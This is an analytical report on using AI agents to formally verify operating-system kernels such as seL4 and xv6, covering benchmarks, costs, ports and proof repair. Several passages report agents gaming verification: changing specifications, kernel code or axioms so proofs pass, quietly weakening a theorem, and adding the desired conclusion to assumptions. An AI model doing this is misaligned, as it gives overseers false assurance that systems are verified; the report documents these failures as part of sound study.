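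The models that weren't fine-tuned provide better evidence. They were pretrained on the same internet text and proved almost nothing, so the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have simply recited memorized proofs. Fine-tuning may still have helped them use material they had partly learned in pretraining. A cleaner test would use theorems that people proved after the model's training ended.

AI agents can run programs and read files as they work, which makes leakage even easier because they may be able to look up the answer. For this reason, He et al. turned off web search for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

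### From theorems proved to effort saved

Suppose that the theorems a model can prove account for a share f of all the human effort. If the model proves them at no cost and people do the rest as before, the remaining effort is 1 − f, so the total falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If the model handles 40% of the effort, the total falls by a factor of only 1.67. The model would have to handle 90% to cut the total tenfold.

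Nobody recorded how long each seL4 theorem took, but lines of proof give a rough idea. Stepwise's 2,167 theorems had 6,235 lines of human proof between them, or 2.9 lines each. The theorems it failed to prove had about 11,000 lines, or 16 to 18 each. Stepwise therefore covered about three quarters of the theorems but only 36.2% of the lines:

| Share of effort saved, if measured by | f | Total effort falls by a factor of |
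|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved | 77.6% | 4.5 |
| Lines of proof | 36.2% | 1.6 |

The second row is the better guide, because Klein and colleagues found that effort on seL4 rose roughly in proportion to lines of proof. On that basis, seL4's 11 person-years of refinement proof would have fallen to about 7. The seL4 team estimated that a second kernel would take 8 person-years, about 5.3 of them for proof, and that total would fall to 6.1. The saving would be useful but would hardly change the economics of verified kernels.

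Even this may overstate the savings, because the proportional relationship doesn't establish whether a line in a long proof takes as much effort as a line in a short one. If each line in the unproved theorems had taken people twice as long, Stepwise's share of the effort would be 22%, and the total effort would fall by a factor of less than 1.3.

He and colleagues give a much higher figure, and say that Stepwise reduces the effort of writing proofs by 79.8% on average. They arrived at it by giving Stepwise the first part of each human proof and asking it to finish. If it needed the first 30% of the lines, they counted a saving of 70%. If it needed no help at all, they counted 100%. They then averaged over theorems, so a one-line proof counted as much as a proof of a hundred lines. (Another version of the paper uses a different formula on the same results and gives 71.1%.)

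Stepwise could already prove 77.6% of the theorems alone, so the partial proofs account for only about two percentage points of the 79.8%. With half of each human proof supplied, the share completed rose to 79.2%, and with nine tenths supplied it was still only 86%. A human start therefore did not help much with the hard theorems. This matters for the forecast because an obvious way to use such a tool is to have an expert begin a proof and hand over the routine part.

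An expert could also split a long proof into short lemmas, state each one, and leave the model to prove them. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which might save more than 36% of the effort because Stepwise is good at short proofs. The expert would still have to find the right lemmas, and no study here measured how much of the total work that takes.

Computing costs are less of an obstacle. Stepwise found 58% of its proofs within ten minutes and 81% within two hours, on a server with six high-end graphics processors. When He and colleagues replaced their own model with commercial ones, the search cost about $4.10 per theorem. At that price, attempting all 29,125 theorems in the dataset once would cost about $120,000. By comparison, the seL4 team's figure of $362 per line of code implies about $3.1 million for the original kernel and its proof.

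### Newer models

The best published results on seL4 come from models that are small and, by December 2026 standards, old. He et al. tried DeepSeek v3.2, a larger general-purpose model, on a sample of 200 theorems. It proved 5.5% when it wrote whole proofs. Step-by-step search raised that to 12.5%, adding examples of similar steps and relevant lemmas raised it to 33%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52%. This more than ninefold improvement required no change to the model, which had no special training in seL4's proofs. Stepwise's trained model reached 70%.

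No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on a large set of seL4's theorems. The failed attempts by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are weak evidence of how newer models would perform, because they involved only one theorem, the models are about a year old, and the prompt apparently left out the library the theorem depends on. An agent with access to seL4's files could search for a lemma before citing it, which might prevent many of the naming errors that dominated Stepwise's failures.

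Results elsewhere give some reason to expect a large improvement. In November 2026, *AutoSpec* reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 had proved 73% of 159 program-verification tasks in Lean, with up to 100 turns per task. This figure isn't directly comparable to Stepwise's 77.6% because the tasks involve algorithms automatically translated into Lean, not an operating system. To estimate the labour saved, it would be more useful to know what share of seL4's lines of proof such an agent could replace, particularly in proofs longer than ten lines.

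## Kernel proofs written from scratch by AI agents

Tests on seL4's theorems can't show whether a model could verify a kernel that nobody has verified before. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (September 2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich report using AI agents to verify one, the small but complete Unix-like kernel xv6, in 102 days. If both worked on all 102 days, the total would be about 0.93 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4's specifications, tools and proofs. But the agents needed a great deal of direction, and the two people who gave it knew the kernel and this kind of proof unusually well.

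### Coding agents and long proofs

The systems that researchers tested on seL4 mostly failed on proofs longer than ten lines. Kan, Kan and Ertel got much further with an ordinary coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026). They deleted the proofs from finished projects and had the agent replace them one lemma at a time. The agent could read the project's files, look for similar lemmas and choose its own approach. After each attempt, a control program ran the proof assistant and returned the failed line, the error message and the remaining goal. The agent could retry up to 30 times. Other checks rejected placeholders, new axioms and altered lemmas, and stopped any proof step that ran longer than five minutes.

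With the model Claude Opus 4.7, the agent proved every lemma it attempted:

| Project | Lemmas | Proved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris, a logic for concurrent programs | 4,257 | 79% |
| Safety of Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% |
| reglang, a theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% |
| Parts of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean | 72 | 90% |

Only reglang allows a direct comparison with specialised proof systems, which had proved about one in eight of its theorems. Those systems ran on older models, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from letting the agent choose its own method.

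As with the seL4 tests, some of the success could be due to memorisation, since Iris's proofs are public and even the 72 Lean lemmas have counterparts in Rocq. But the agent had no network access, and its Iris proofs differed from the originals except for trivial one-liners.

Proof length was no longer the barrier for the agent, which wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. Under the same controls, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 often failed beyond about 50 lines. But people had still written the definitions and stated every lemma, and neither definitions nor lemma statements existed for xv6.

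### xv6 compared with seL4

MIT wrote xv6 for teaching. According to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*, it was inspired by Unix Version 6, and students extend it in small programming exercises. It has about three quarters as much code as seL4, but it isn't a microkernel, since its file system (about 30% of the code) and device drivers run with full privilege.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
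|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Isolating programs from each other | Teaching |
| Size | About 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| File system | Outside the kernel | Inside the kernel |
| Processor cores in the proof | One | Eight |
| Interrupts while the kernel runs | At a few chosen points | Through much of the kernel |
| Devices that access memory directly | Outside the proof | Disk controller included |
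| Subject of the main proof | C code, with a separate proof for the binary | The binary |
| Confidentiality | Proved, except for timing | Not proved |

Concurrency makes xv6 the harder kernel to verify per line of code. One core can be creating a file while another deletes one, a timer interrupt moves one of the two programs to a third core, and the disk controller writes to memory independently of the cores.

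The seL4 team considered the freedom to rearrange code essential to finishing on time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mostly left theirs unchanged and "forced the proof to work with the code". Apart from fixing bugs, they removed a debugging feature, made the kernel's own messages follow the locking rules and changed how the kernel numbers processes. An earlier project, Hyperkernel, had verified a kernel related to xv6 with automatic solvers, but only after redesigning its interface and giving up concurrency.

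### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. It assumes a mathematical model of a computer with eight cores that follow RISC-V, an open processor standard. The computer also has a disk, a serial console and a power supply that can fail at any moment. The text on the console must be one of the outputs allowed for what the user has typed, whatever order the cores and devices act in.

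Under the theorem, if the user types `echo hello world`, the machine may print `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. An October revision extended the theorem to files, pipes and reboots. For example, a user who saves a word in a file and restarts the machine must be able to find it with a search command.

A faulty page table, a missed interrupt or a buffer overflow could each cause incorrect output, so the proof must cover all of them. The proof also shows that the kernel's invariants hold whatever instructions an ordinary program executes. If the user overwrites the command shell with junk, the guarantee about console output no longer holds, but the kernel itself stays intact.

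Several guarantees that an operator would want are missing:

- **Progress.** The theorem restricts what the machine may print but doesn't require it to print anything.
- **Confidentiality.** One program might still learn another's secrets.
- **Availability.** The kernel handles a shortage of memory, but it still halts if it runs out of entries in its table of open files' disk records.
- **All RISC-V hardware.** The proof assumes that cores see each other's writes in a more orderly way than the standard requires. It doesn't cover chips that use the standard's full freedom.

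The guarantee also depends on the model of the computer. The processor model comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, and the proof exposed a bug in that model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the models of memory and devices themselves, then compared them with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 test cases revealed 35 discrepancies. For instance, the modeled disk always handled requests in order, but the emulator's did not, so they had to correct the model and redo part of the disk driver's proof. The board has no disk of the type xv6 uses, so they could test the disk model only against the emulator.

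### Dividing the proof among agents

Eight cores can interleave their steps in far too many ways for anyone to consider them one by one. Concurrent separation logic avoids the problem by tracking which part of the system owns each piece of memory. Suppose that several cores add to a shared counter, and a lock protects it:

1. While no core holds the lock, the lock owns the counter.
2. A core that acquires the lock receives ownership of the counter, so no other core can read or write it.
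3. The core adds one. The proof can treat this step as if no other core existed.
4. To release the lock, the core has to give ownership back.

If the proof of every function follows such rules, a general theorem guarantees that the whole system is correct under every interleaving. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built their framework on Iris and extended these rules to page tables, interrupts, devices and power failures.

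Ownership also lets agents work on different functions at the same time. Each function has separate files for its specification, its machine instructions, its proof and the links to the functions it calls. A proof can assume that the called functions meet their specifications, but the link files must eventually supply the real proofs, all the way back to the first instruction that the processor executes. Early in the project, when a single file held everything, agents often changed a specification to make its proof easier.

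People did not have to check most of the specifications carefully, because the top-level proof fails if they don't fit together. For example, xv6 had one routine for printing programs' output to the serial console and another for printing the kernel's own messages. Each routine had a correct proof, but each proof assumed that its routine had sole control of the console hardware, so the top-level proof failed. The conflict came from a real bug in which the two routines could overflow the hardware's buffer if they wrote at the same time.

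Up to eight Claude Code sessions ran at once, each in its own copy of a shared repository. The agents committed their changes, resolved conflicts, and kept notes on designs and failed approaches. These notes grew to 165,000 lines. For large changes, a stronger model planned the work and passed well-defined tasks to cheaper ones.

The result is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which agents wrote 1.27 million and other programs generated the rest. About 725,000 lines concern the xv6 kernel itself, or 109 for every line of its code, compared with 19 for seL4. Working with machine instructions and eight cores explains some of the difference, but the agents also wrote more than they needed to. An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, with some supervision, and the Lean version was about half as long. The length of agent-written proofs, unlike that of seL4's, is a poor guide to how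 much human work they took.

### What the experts still did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day, totaling 160,000 words. The typical prompt had 13 words and asked an agent to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they chose an abstraction or rejected one that an agent had proposed.

Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at finding abstractions and deciding which part of the kernel should be responsible for what. For the file system, they first specified every operation by its effect on the bytes on the disk. These specifications became long and fragile, and the agents could finish only after the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead.

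On several tasks, agents spent days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including the proof about arbitrary user programs, took three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attributed these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem when they set the task. Failed attempts were cheap and showed them what they had missed.

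Other agents could sometimes help one that was stuck. One agent had spent about two days revising its design for the disk cache proof. Two more agents then reviewed the design, and after about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in another two hours. If this works more generally, experts will have less to do.

Finding out why a proof had failed was harder to delegate. Agents could not prove that `ialloc`, the function that allocates a new file's record on disk, was correct, because another function had a bug. It marked old records as free slightly too early, so two programs could end up using the same one. No agent spotted the bug. One changed the kernel's code to make the proof work, and another added an axiom. The researchers caught the first change because agents had no permission to change the official xv6 code, and the second because an automatic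 report listed every axiom in use. An agent pointed out that the theorem about crashes was still vacuous only after the researchers asked whether the project was finished.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour in 2025. Its author had Claude Code translate a 2009 research paper about concurrent programs into Lean, starting from an empty repository. The author wrote almost no Lean and acted as a "project manager", setting each task, judging the result and redirecting the agent when it went off course. Halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines. Most steps took more than one attempt, and the author thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

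A rare type of mistake caused most of the harm. The agent would misunderstand a concept without causing an error, write the misunderstanding into comments and later rely on them. Only someone experienced in formal proof could fix the resulting problems. In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble with agents' unstated assumptions, and often started new agents and had them explain the state of the project. Agents were still failing in much the same way as a year earlier, but they now got enough right between failures to save a lot of time.

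Experts had much the same role in another project (Lean, 2026). Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for Move, a language for smart contracts, in 39,000 lines. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

### Effort and cost compared with seL4

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not report their hours. The figure of 0.93 person-years is a ceiling for the two of them, and how impressive it looks depends on the comparison:

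| Work by people | Person-years | Multiple of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's specifications, tools and proofs | 20 | 22 |
| Proof of a second kernel with seL4's methods (the team's estimate) | 6 | 6.5 |
| CertiKOS, a verified multicore kernel of about 6,500 lines | 3 | 3.2 |

The first comparison is too generous to the agents because Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who had to build a framework as the seL4 team did, could start from Iris and an existing processor model. CertiKOS is closest to xv6 in size and also runs on several cores, but it has no Unix-style file system, and its proof leaves out devices that access memory directly and some of the hardware's work on page tables. The agents probably reduced the effort by more than a factor of three, but a factor of 20 would be hard to defend.

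The two researchers supervising the work had expertise that few organisations could find, which also limits what can be concluded. Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors, and both had published work on verified file systems since 2015.

The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the rental of several computers. Claude's sessions totaled 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq. Metered pricing would probably have cost more, since Kan and colleagues found that a subscription significantly reduced the cost of their own experiments.

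Labor probably cost more than the model subscriptions. seL4's figure of $362 per line implies about $139,000 per person-year. At that rate, 0.93 person-years would cost $129,000, more than 40 times the cost of the subscriptions. Cheaper models would save little on a similar project, and the cost will fall much further only if agents need less expert direction.

### From a teaching kernel to a production kernel

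Production kernels often sacrifice simplicity for speed. The xv6 proof handles compiler optimisations well because it covers the final machine instructions. In one place, the compiler replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a large constant, and the proof shows that the replacement is correct. xv6 offers less evidence about hand-tuned code, such as seL4's fast path for passing messages.

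Larger kernels would also slow the agents down. Building and checking the xv6 development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and agents have to recheck the affected parts after every change. The slowest work was strengthening existing specifications, since one change could affect many files. With a kernel several times larger, agents would have more files to update and would wait longer between attempts.

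Security theorems would take new work too. The xv6 theorem covers one run of the machine at a time. Proving confidentiality requires showing that an observer can't tell apart two runs that differ only in a secret, so more lemmas of the same kind would not be enough. On seL4, the security proofs took another 4.1 person-years.

The xv6 proofs would also be hard for people to take over. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't read them, and to speed up checking, they let agents replace general-purpose tactics with long arguments written for a single case. Kan and colleagues, by contrast, had a fresh agent tidy each accepted proof using criteria such as conciseness and robustness, then rechecked the result. In the example they print, a proof that spelled out every trivial case shrank to about the length of the expert's original. Because the xv6 project optimised for checking speed instead, maintaining its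 proofs will probably require agents.

*Nitro Isolation Engine*, a 2025 announcement, describes verified production software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon's servers, with theorems about both integrity and confidentiality. Engineers designed it for verification from the start, wrote it in a restricted form of Rust, and built their own proof automation in Isabelle/HOL. An agent verifying an existing industrial kernel would have none of these advantages.

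Others are using AI on parts of kernels. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes work on Binder, which Android programs use to exchange messages. AI provers write the proofs where they can, and Lean checks every proof. When the tools can't process a piece of code, engineers write a substitute model and use automatic checks to keep it consistent with the original.

Benchmarks for coding agents also include kernel proofs. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote* (2026) lists 849 tasks in one collection, 361 of them from two kernels that people had already verified. As of early December 2026, xv6 appears to be the only complete kernel that agents have helped verify from scratch.

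## Ports to new processors and proof maintenance

A finished kernel proof covers one version of the code on one kind of processor, so someone has to keep extending and repairing it as manufacturers release new processors and developers add features. Language models look well suited to this work because they can follow the existing proof. Experiments on other software mostly support this when the theorems stay the same. But some of the most expensive changes to seL4 alter its invariants, and agents have needed closer supervision for such changes.

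### What a port has to redo

Much of seL4 works the same way on every processor, so lemmas about the scheduler's queues, for example, carry over to a port with little change. Page tables require more new work. When a program asks for a page of memory, the kernel writes a page-table entry and makes the processor discard any outdated copy, but the entry format and the instructions differ between Arm, Intel and RISC-V processors. Engineers therefore have to specify these operations afresh, find invariants for the new tables and prove the code correct again. Page tables also appear in the abstract specification, so the security proofs need new cases too.

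The kernel calls short machine-specific routines, for instance to clear a cache. The main proofs assume that these routines behave as engineers have described them. Engineers write new descriptions for each port, and a proof checker can't detect mistakes in them.

The port to 64-bit Arm also introduced two kinds of object that seL4's security proofs had never covered: virtual processors, which run guest operating systems, and floating-point units, which do arithmetic on fractions. The kernel loads these objects' contents into physical registers, where they may remain after it switches to another program, according to a 2026 seL4 Summit abstract by Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends the proofs. If a billing program left a customer's meter reading in a register and the next program could read it, confidentiality would fail even though neither program had touched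 the other's memory. Barry's team needed new proof techniques for this.

Even two circuit boards with the same type of processor used to need separate proof work. A board's devices and their memory addresses become constants in the kernel. The proofs relied on the particular values of these constants, and even a simple change required an expert. Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reports in the seL4 Summit abstracts (2025) that the proofs originally held for only 5 of the 29 boards that seL4 supported.

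Klein's team has been making the proofs generic. A proof that two memory regions don't overlap might compare two fixed addresses, while a generic version needs only the condition that one region ends before the other begins. A tool can check that condition for each new board. Within a year, the share of Arm boards with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90%, and one new board needed no work from proof engineers. Klein credits abstraction and conventional automation and doesn't mention AI. AI would have little to add where an existing proof already covers the new board.

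### How long seL4's ports have taken

Ports to a new processor architecture take much longer. The dates below come from the seL4 project's announcement of the Intel proof, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) and Proofcraft's news page (2026).

| Announced | Proof | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Functional correctness | 64-bit Intel |
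| July 2021 | Integrity | 64-bit RISC-V |
| December 2021 | Confidentiality | 64-bit RISC-V |
| April 2024 | Functional correctness | 64-bit Arm |
| April 2025 | Integrity | 64-bit Arm |
| June 2026 | Functional correctness of the mixed-criticality version | 64-bit RISC-V |
| August 2026 | Confidentiality | 64-bit Arm |

The mixed-criticality version of seL4 has processor-time budgets, and Heiser did not expect its proof to be finished until 2027. Proofcraft calls this version seL4's largest new feature and will now port its correctness proof to 64-bit Arm. The proof would not cover the budgets on a substation controller with an Arm processor until that port is finished.

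These dates show elapsed time, not effort. The three Arm proofs span 28 months, but Proofcraft was also working on the mixed-criticality version, the generic board proofs and a multicore version of seL4 during that time. Going from integrity to confidentiality took five months on RISC-V and sixteen on Arm. The new Arm objects may explain part of the difference, but so may staffing. Proofcraft says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre funded the Arm security proofs and that the US defence research agency DARPA is funding the coming port, but it doesn't give sums or person-months.

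The proofs for some ports stay incomplete for years. The 2018 proof of seL4 for Intel processors left out the fast path for messages, virtual machine extensions, the compiled binary and the security properties. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* still lists only functional correctness for Intel.

Proofcraft's announcements of the 2026 proofs don't mention AI, and neither the company nor the seL4 Foundation appears to have published a position on using it for kernel proofs. The nearest thing is a talk at the 2026 seL4 Summit, in which John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described agents that develop models, code, tests and formal contracts for programs running on seL4, rather than for the kernel itself. Proofcraft is part of that project.

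### What breaks when the kernel changes

The best published figure for the effort needed to re-verify a kernel after a change is still seL4's one person-year, about a tenth of the effort behind its original refinement proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) identifies the change as the addition of reply capabilities, which let a program answer a request. It also quotes an old objection to program proofs, that a researcher would have to be fanatical to spend years on one and would still want an assurance that the software wouldn't change.

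A feature that Proofcraft delivered in June 2026 shows why a small change can have wide effects. seL4 can divide programs into domains and control the flow of information between them. Developers used to compile a schedule into the kernel that fixed how much time each domain got for as long as the system ran. The information-flow proof depended on the schedule being fixed, because a schedule that varies with a secret can leak it.

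The fixed schedule was awkward because a virtual machine may need long turns while it starts, but the system needs short turns afterwards so that every domain can respond quickly. seL4 15.0.0 therefore lets a system load new schedules while it is running.

While the schedule was a constant, nobody had to prove that a kernel operation left it intact. Once it can change, the proof needs three additions:

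1. An invariant that the schedule is well formed. It might require, for instance, that the current position always lies inside the schedule.
2. A proof that every kernel operation preserves this invariant, even if the operation has nothing to do with scheduling.
3. An argument that changing the schedule doesn't give any domain information it shouldn't have.

The second addition involves many similar small proofs, which an agent could probably write. For the other two, someone has to decide what should be true.

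Good design can also prevent proofs from breaking. Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney reported at the 2026 seL4 Summit on an effort to prove that seL4 prevents information leaks through timing. The work had broken many existing correctness proofs until the team rethought its approach and removed the main cause. A faster repair tool would have helped fix the broken proofs, but the redesign left fewer to repair.

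### Agents with a proof to follow

The closest published analogy to a port comes from CertiCoq, a verified compiler that can translate programs into either of two simpler forms, CPS and ANF. Experts had taken several months to prove the CPS translation correct. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code to adapt their proof to ANF. The agent first tried to complete a partial proof that a person had abandoned, and stalled. When it restarted with the CPS proof as a template, it finished in about 96 hours of elapsed time. Human work was limited to guidance, review and correcting two tactics in one file. Nobody logged the hours this took, so the comparison with several months is only approximate.

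The agent adapted the overall argument well, but it struggled with the file that most resembled the template. It copied the old proof wholesale and then slowly fixed errors one by one, instead of working out what had to change. Processor ports may run into the same problem, because much of the work consists of making near-copies of existing proofs.

The template also failed at one point, because the CPS proof's method for covering programs that run forever didn't work for ANF. The agent got past the obstacle by quietly weakening the statement it was proving, and later found a counterexample that explained why the method had failed. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when the final theorem needed the stronger version. A kernel port has similar gaps wherever the new processor has a feature the old one lacked, such as Arm's virtual processors.

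Paraskevopoulou attributes the success to a closely related proof, an expert who could see the correspondences, and a capable model. The coming port of seL4's mixed-criticality version would meet all three conditions, with the same version on RISC-V and the ordinary kernel on Arm as templates. No published study appears to have tried an agent on a port of seL4's proofs, so this port would be a useful test.

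In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research describe using AI agents for several tasks, including porting and refactoring. The porting moved existing proofs to a new verification framework, not to a new processor. The agents also built verified data structures and translated unverified code into a formal language. Three experts using the agents finished all the tasks in two weeks, and estimated that the proof work would have taken about half a year by hand. If they meant half a person-year, the agents reduced the effort from about 26 person-weeks to 6, a factor of roughly four. The estimate is the experts' own and covers all the tasks together, and Ioannidis and colleagues call their account anecdotal. The experts mainly described problems and reviewed specifications, but occasionally had to supply a key invariant.

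### How well models repair broken proofs

Xu and Odersky (2026), in *Agentic Proof Automation*, recorded 189 tasks that agents attempted while proving the safety of a programming language's type system in Lean. The models date from 2025. Three of the categories allow a comparison between repair and other work:

| Task | Completed | Tasks needing human help | Average checks by Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
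| Repairing a proof after a change | 43 of 48 | 8% | 4.9 |
| Proving a new theorem | 41 of 51 | 20% | 8.3 |
| Refactoring definitions and proofs | 28 of 35 | 23% | 6.6 |

Xu and Odersky think repair was easier because a broken proof still shows the intended approach. In one case, they added memory that programs can modify, which broke proofs throughout the project. An agent took 14 minutes to fix ten problems in one file. It also reported that one theorem had become unprovable because the new rules let a program read memory it had no permission to use. The researchers then corrected the faulty definitions.

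*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but more controlled experiment in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken proofs from their own projects. Six were real failures from the projects' histories, and the researchers created the other six by deleting working proofs. With up to four attempts per run, the model repaired the artificial failures in all 54 runs but the real ones in only 38 of 54. Tests in which a model must replace a deleted proof, including most of those on seL4, may therefore overstate how well models handle actual maintenance.

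Across all the workflows, Isabelle accepted 144 repairs, but in six of them the model had changed something outside the proof. One of the six added the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, which made the proof trivial. Restricting the model to replacing the body of the proof prevented such changes, and the model succeeded only slightly less often, in 29 of 36 runs compared with 31 in the equivalent workflow without the restriction. But a maintainer can't use the restriction when the theorem or an invariant has to change.

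CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a C program no longer uses. Its proof relied on older objects never pointing to newer ones, but new support for modifying existing objects made this false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes repairing the proof with OpenAI's agent Codex. Codex proposed a new invariant requiring the collector to keep a record of every pointer from an older object to a newer one. Wang judged that this was the right condition, and Codex then updated the proof to use it.

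The repair took 12 calendar days, 59.3 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts, on top of earlier human groundwork. Rocq accepted the main theorem on the eighth day. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption, so the guarantee would not have covered the programs that the new feature was for. The mistake predated the agent, and Rocq's successful check had not revealed it. About a fifth of the prompts came in the last three days, after the main theorem had passed.

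Small changes can also accumulate. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), by Woodcock's group, describes a model of a water-tank controller whose developers used ChatGPT to help fill in ten missing proofs. Isabelle eventually accepted the whole project without placeholders or added axioms, but an audit then found that 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed. Some changes were necessary, such as supplying missing definitions. However, the safety limit had gone from "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", and the final theorem now assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove. With stricter control over edits, the group later proved all ten original obligations, although a link between the controller's operation and the final theorem is still missing.

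### Should anyone have to maintain a generated proof?

Proofs written by AI agents tend to be long, as the xv6 project showed. The main ANF file has about twice as many lines as its human-written counterpart. *Proof-Refactor*, by Fu, Liu and colleagues, observes that generated proofs often compile but remain hard to read, maintain and reuse. An engineer who needs to know why such a proof has stopped working may first have to understand thousands of lines.

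When the proof of a small lemma breaks but the lemma's statement hasn't changed, nobody needs to understand the old proof, because any proof that the checker accepts is as good as any other. An agent can delete the broken proof and try to write a new one, and the repair experiments suggest that this often works.

Regenerating a proof is less attractive for larger changes. The old proof contains information about why the theorem holds, which seems to be why repair was easier than new proof for Xu and Odersky's agents. Clutter also hides which assumptions a proof needs. Wang spent time removing obsolete lemmas because they would have obscured those assumptions and made the next repair harder. Regeneration is also slow on a big project. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, lists long build times and complex dependencies among the problems of using models with Isabelle.

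Agents can both write proofs and tidy them. Fu and colleagues' system extracts parts of a finished proof into separate lemmas, proves those lemmas, and repairs the original proof to use them. The checker then confirms that the theorem still holds, so tidying carries little risk. Zhang and colleagues intend the step-by-step explanations from their seL4 model to help people inspect and repair its proofs. Isabelle checks the proof steps but not the explanations, so the explanations could mislead a maintainer.

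Maintainers could therefore treat the proofs of small lemmas as replaceable, as long as people can still read the definitions, the invariants and the statements of the main lemmas. They would then need a capable model whenever the kernel changed. Paraskevopoulou considers reliance on commercial providers a risk and hopes for better open models. For a kernel that stays in service for decades, readable proofs would give maintainers a fallback.

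## Proofs about the rest of the system: drivers, services and libraries

A controller can fail to open its breaker even if every proof about its kernel is complete and up to date, because drivers, network code, protocol handling and control logic all run above the kernel. Suppose 8,000 amperes are flowing through a line, but the sensor driver misplaces a decimal point and reports 800. seL4 passes on that number unchanged, and the protection program, working as designed, leaves the breaker closed.

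Isolation limits how far such a fault spreads, but it doesn't correct a wrong value. Kry10's safety manual, which Ihor Kuz outlines in the seL4 Summit abstracts, tells designers to protect safety functions from memory corruption, process corruption, faulty inputs and faulty outputs. A verified kernel provides most of the protection against memory corruption. Faulty inputs need another safeguard, such as a second sensor, a plausibility check or a proof about the driver.

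Isolation reduces the amount of code that needs a proof. The substation's sensor driver, protection program and breaker driver still need one, because a fault in any of them can stop the breaker from opening. A fault in the isolated logger would only cause the operator to lose some records.

An operator can also work through these parts one at a time. Robbie VanVossen of DornerWorks describes this approach for satellites in another Summit abstract. Engineers first run all the old flight software in a virtual machine on seL4, then move programs out of it one by one, keeping the system working at every step. A utility could do the same, starting with its protection logic.

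### From proofs of parts to a proof of the whole

Each component's proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, the component guarantees this". The proofs fit together when each guarantee implies the next component's assumption. For the substation, they might look like this:

1. If the sensor works as its model describes, the driver's latest reading is within 1% of the true current and at most 5 milliseconds old.
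2. If readings are that accurate and that fresh, the protection program requests an opening within 10 milliseconds of receiving a reading above the limit.
3. If the breaker driver receives a request, it passes it to the breaker within 2 milliseconds.

Together these guarantee a command within 17 milliseconds of the current going too high and staying there. The 1% error means that, with a limit of 1,000 amperes, the combined guarantee starts only at about 1,010, because a true current of 1,005 could produce a reading of 995.

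The argument also relies on the kernel to prevent any other program from overwriting the readings or the request, and to give each of the three programs its processor time. Guaranteeing processor time requires the version of seL4 with time budgets, whose correctness proof doesn't yet cover 64-bit Arm.

Small mismatches between proofs can invalidate the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose the driver's proof measures a reading's age from when it arrives in memory, while the protection program's proof measures it from when the sensor took the reading. Both proofs are correct, but the 17-millisecond figure no longer follows from them.

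Proofs about components that depend on each other need more care. Suppose two programs exchange messages, and each is guaranteed to send well-formed messages only if everything it has received so far was well formed. Although each guarantee depends on the other, induction shows that every message is well formed. The first message doesn't depend on any earlier one, and if the first *n* messages are well formed, so is the next. The same reasoning can't prove that the programs make progress. If each program is only guaranteed to answer messages, both can meet their guarantees forever without sending anything.

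Another gap separates the kernel's proofs from proofs about programs. In seL4's proofs, a running program can change any memory it has access to, in any way. This suits a security theorem, which must also hold for hostile programs, but it leaves out what a well-behaved program computes. A typical driver proof has the opposite weakness, because it assumes a short description of what the kernel does when the driver sends or waits for a message. Someone has to prove that this description follows from seL4's abstract specification.

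Connecting driver proofs to seL4's theorems is awkward because the theorems are in Isabelle/HOL and many driver proofs use tools with different logics. An engineer who copies a theorem by hand from one tool to another adds the copy to the trusted base. The xv6 project avoided this by putting the kernel, the devices and arbitrary user programs in one framework.

Communication between programs can also undermine a property that held while they were separate. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, gives an example involving caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. An operating system can stop programs from learning about each other through cache timing by dividing up the larger caches, clearing the smaller ones whenever it switches programs, and padding each switch to a fixed length. Suppose one program may send data to another through a shared page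 of memory, but nothing may flow back. The receiver changes what is in the cache when it reads the page, so the sender can time its own access to the page and work out that the receiver has read it. Sison concludes that the system must also clear the shared page's part of the larger cache.

### Drivers and services on seL4

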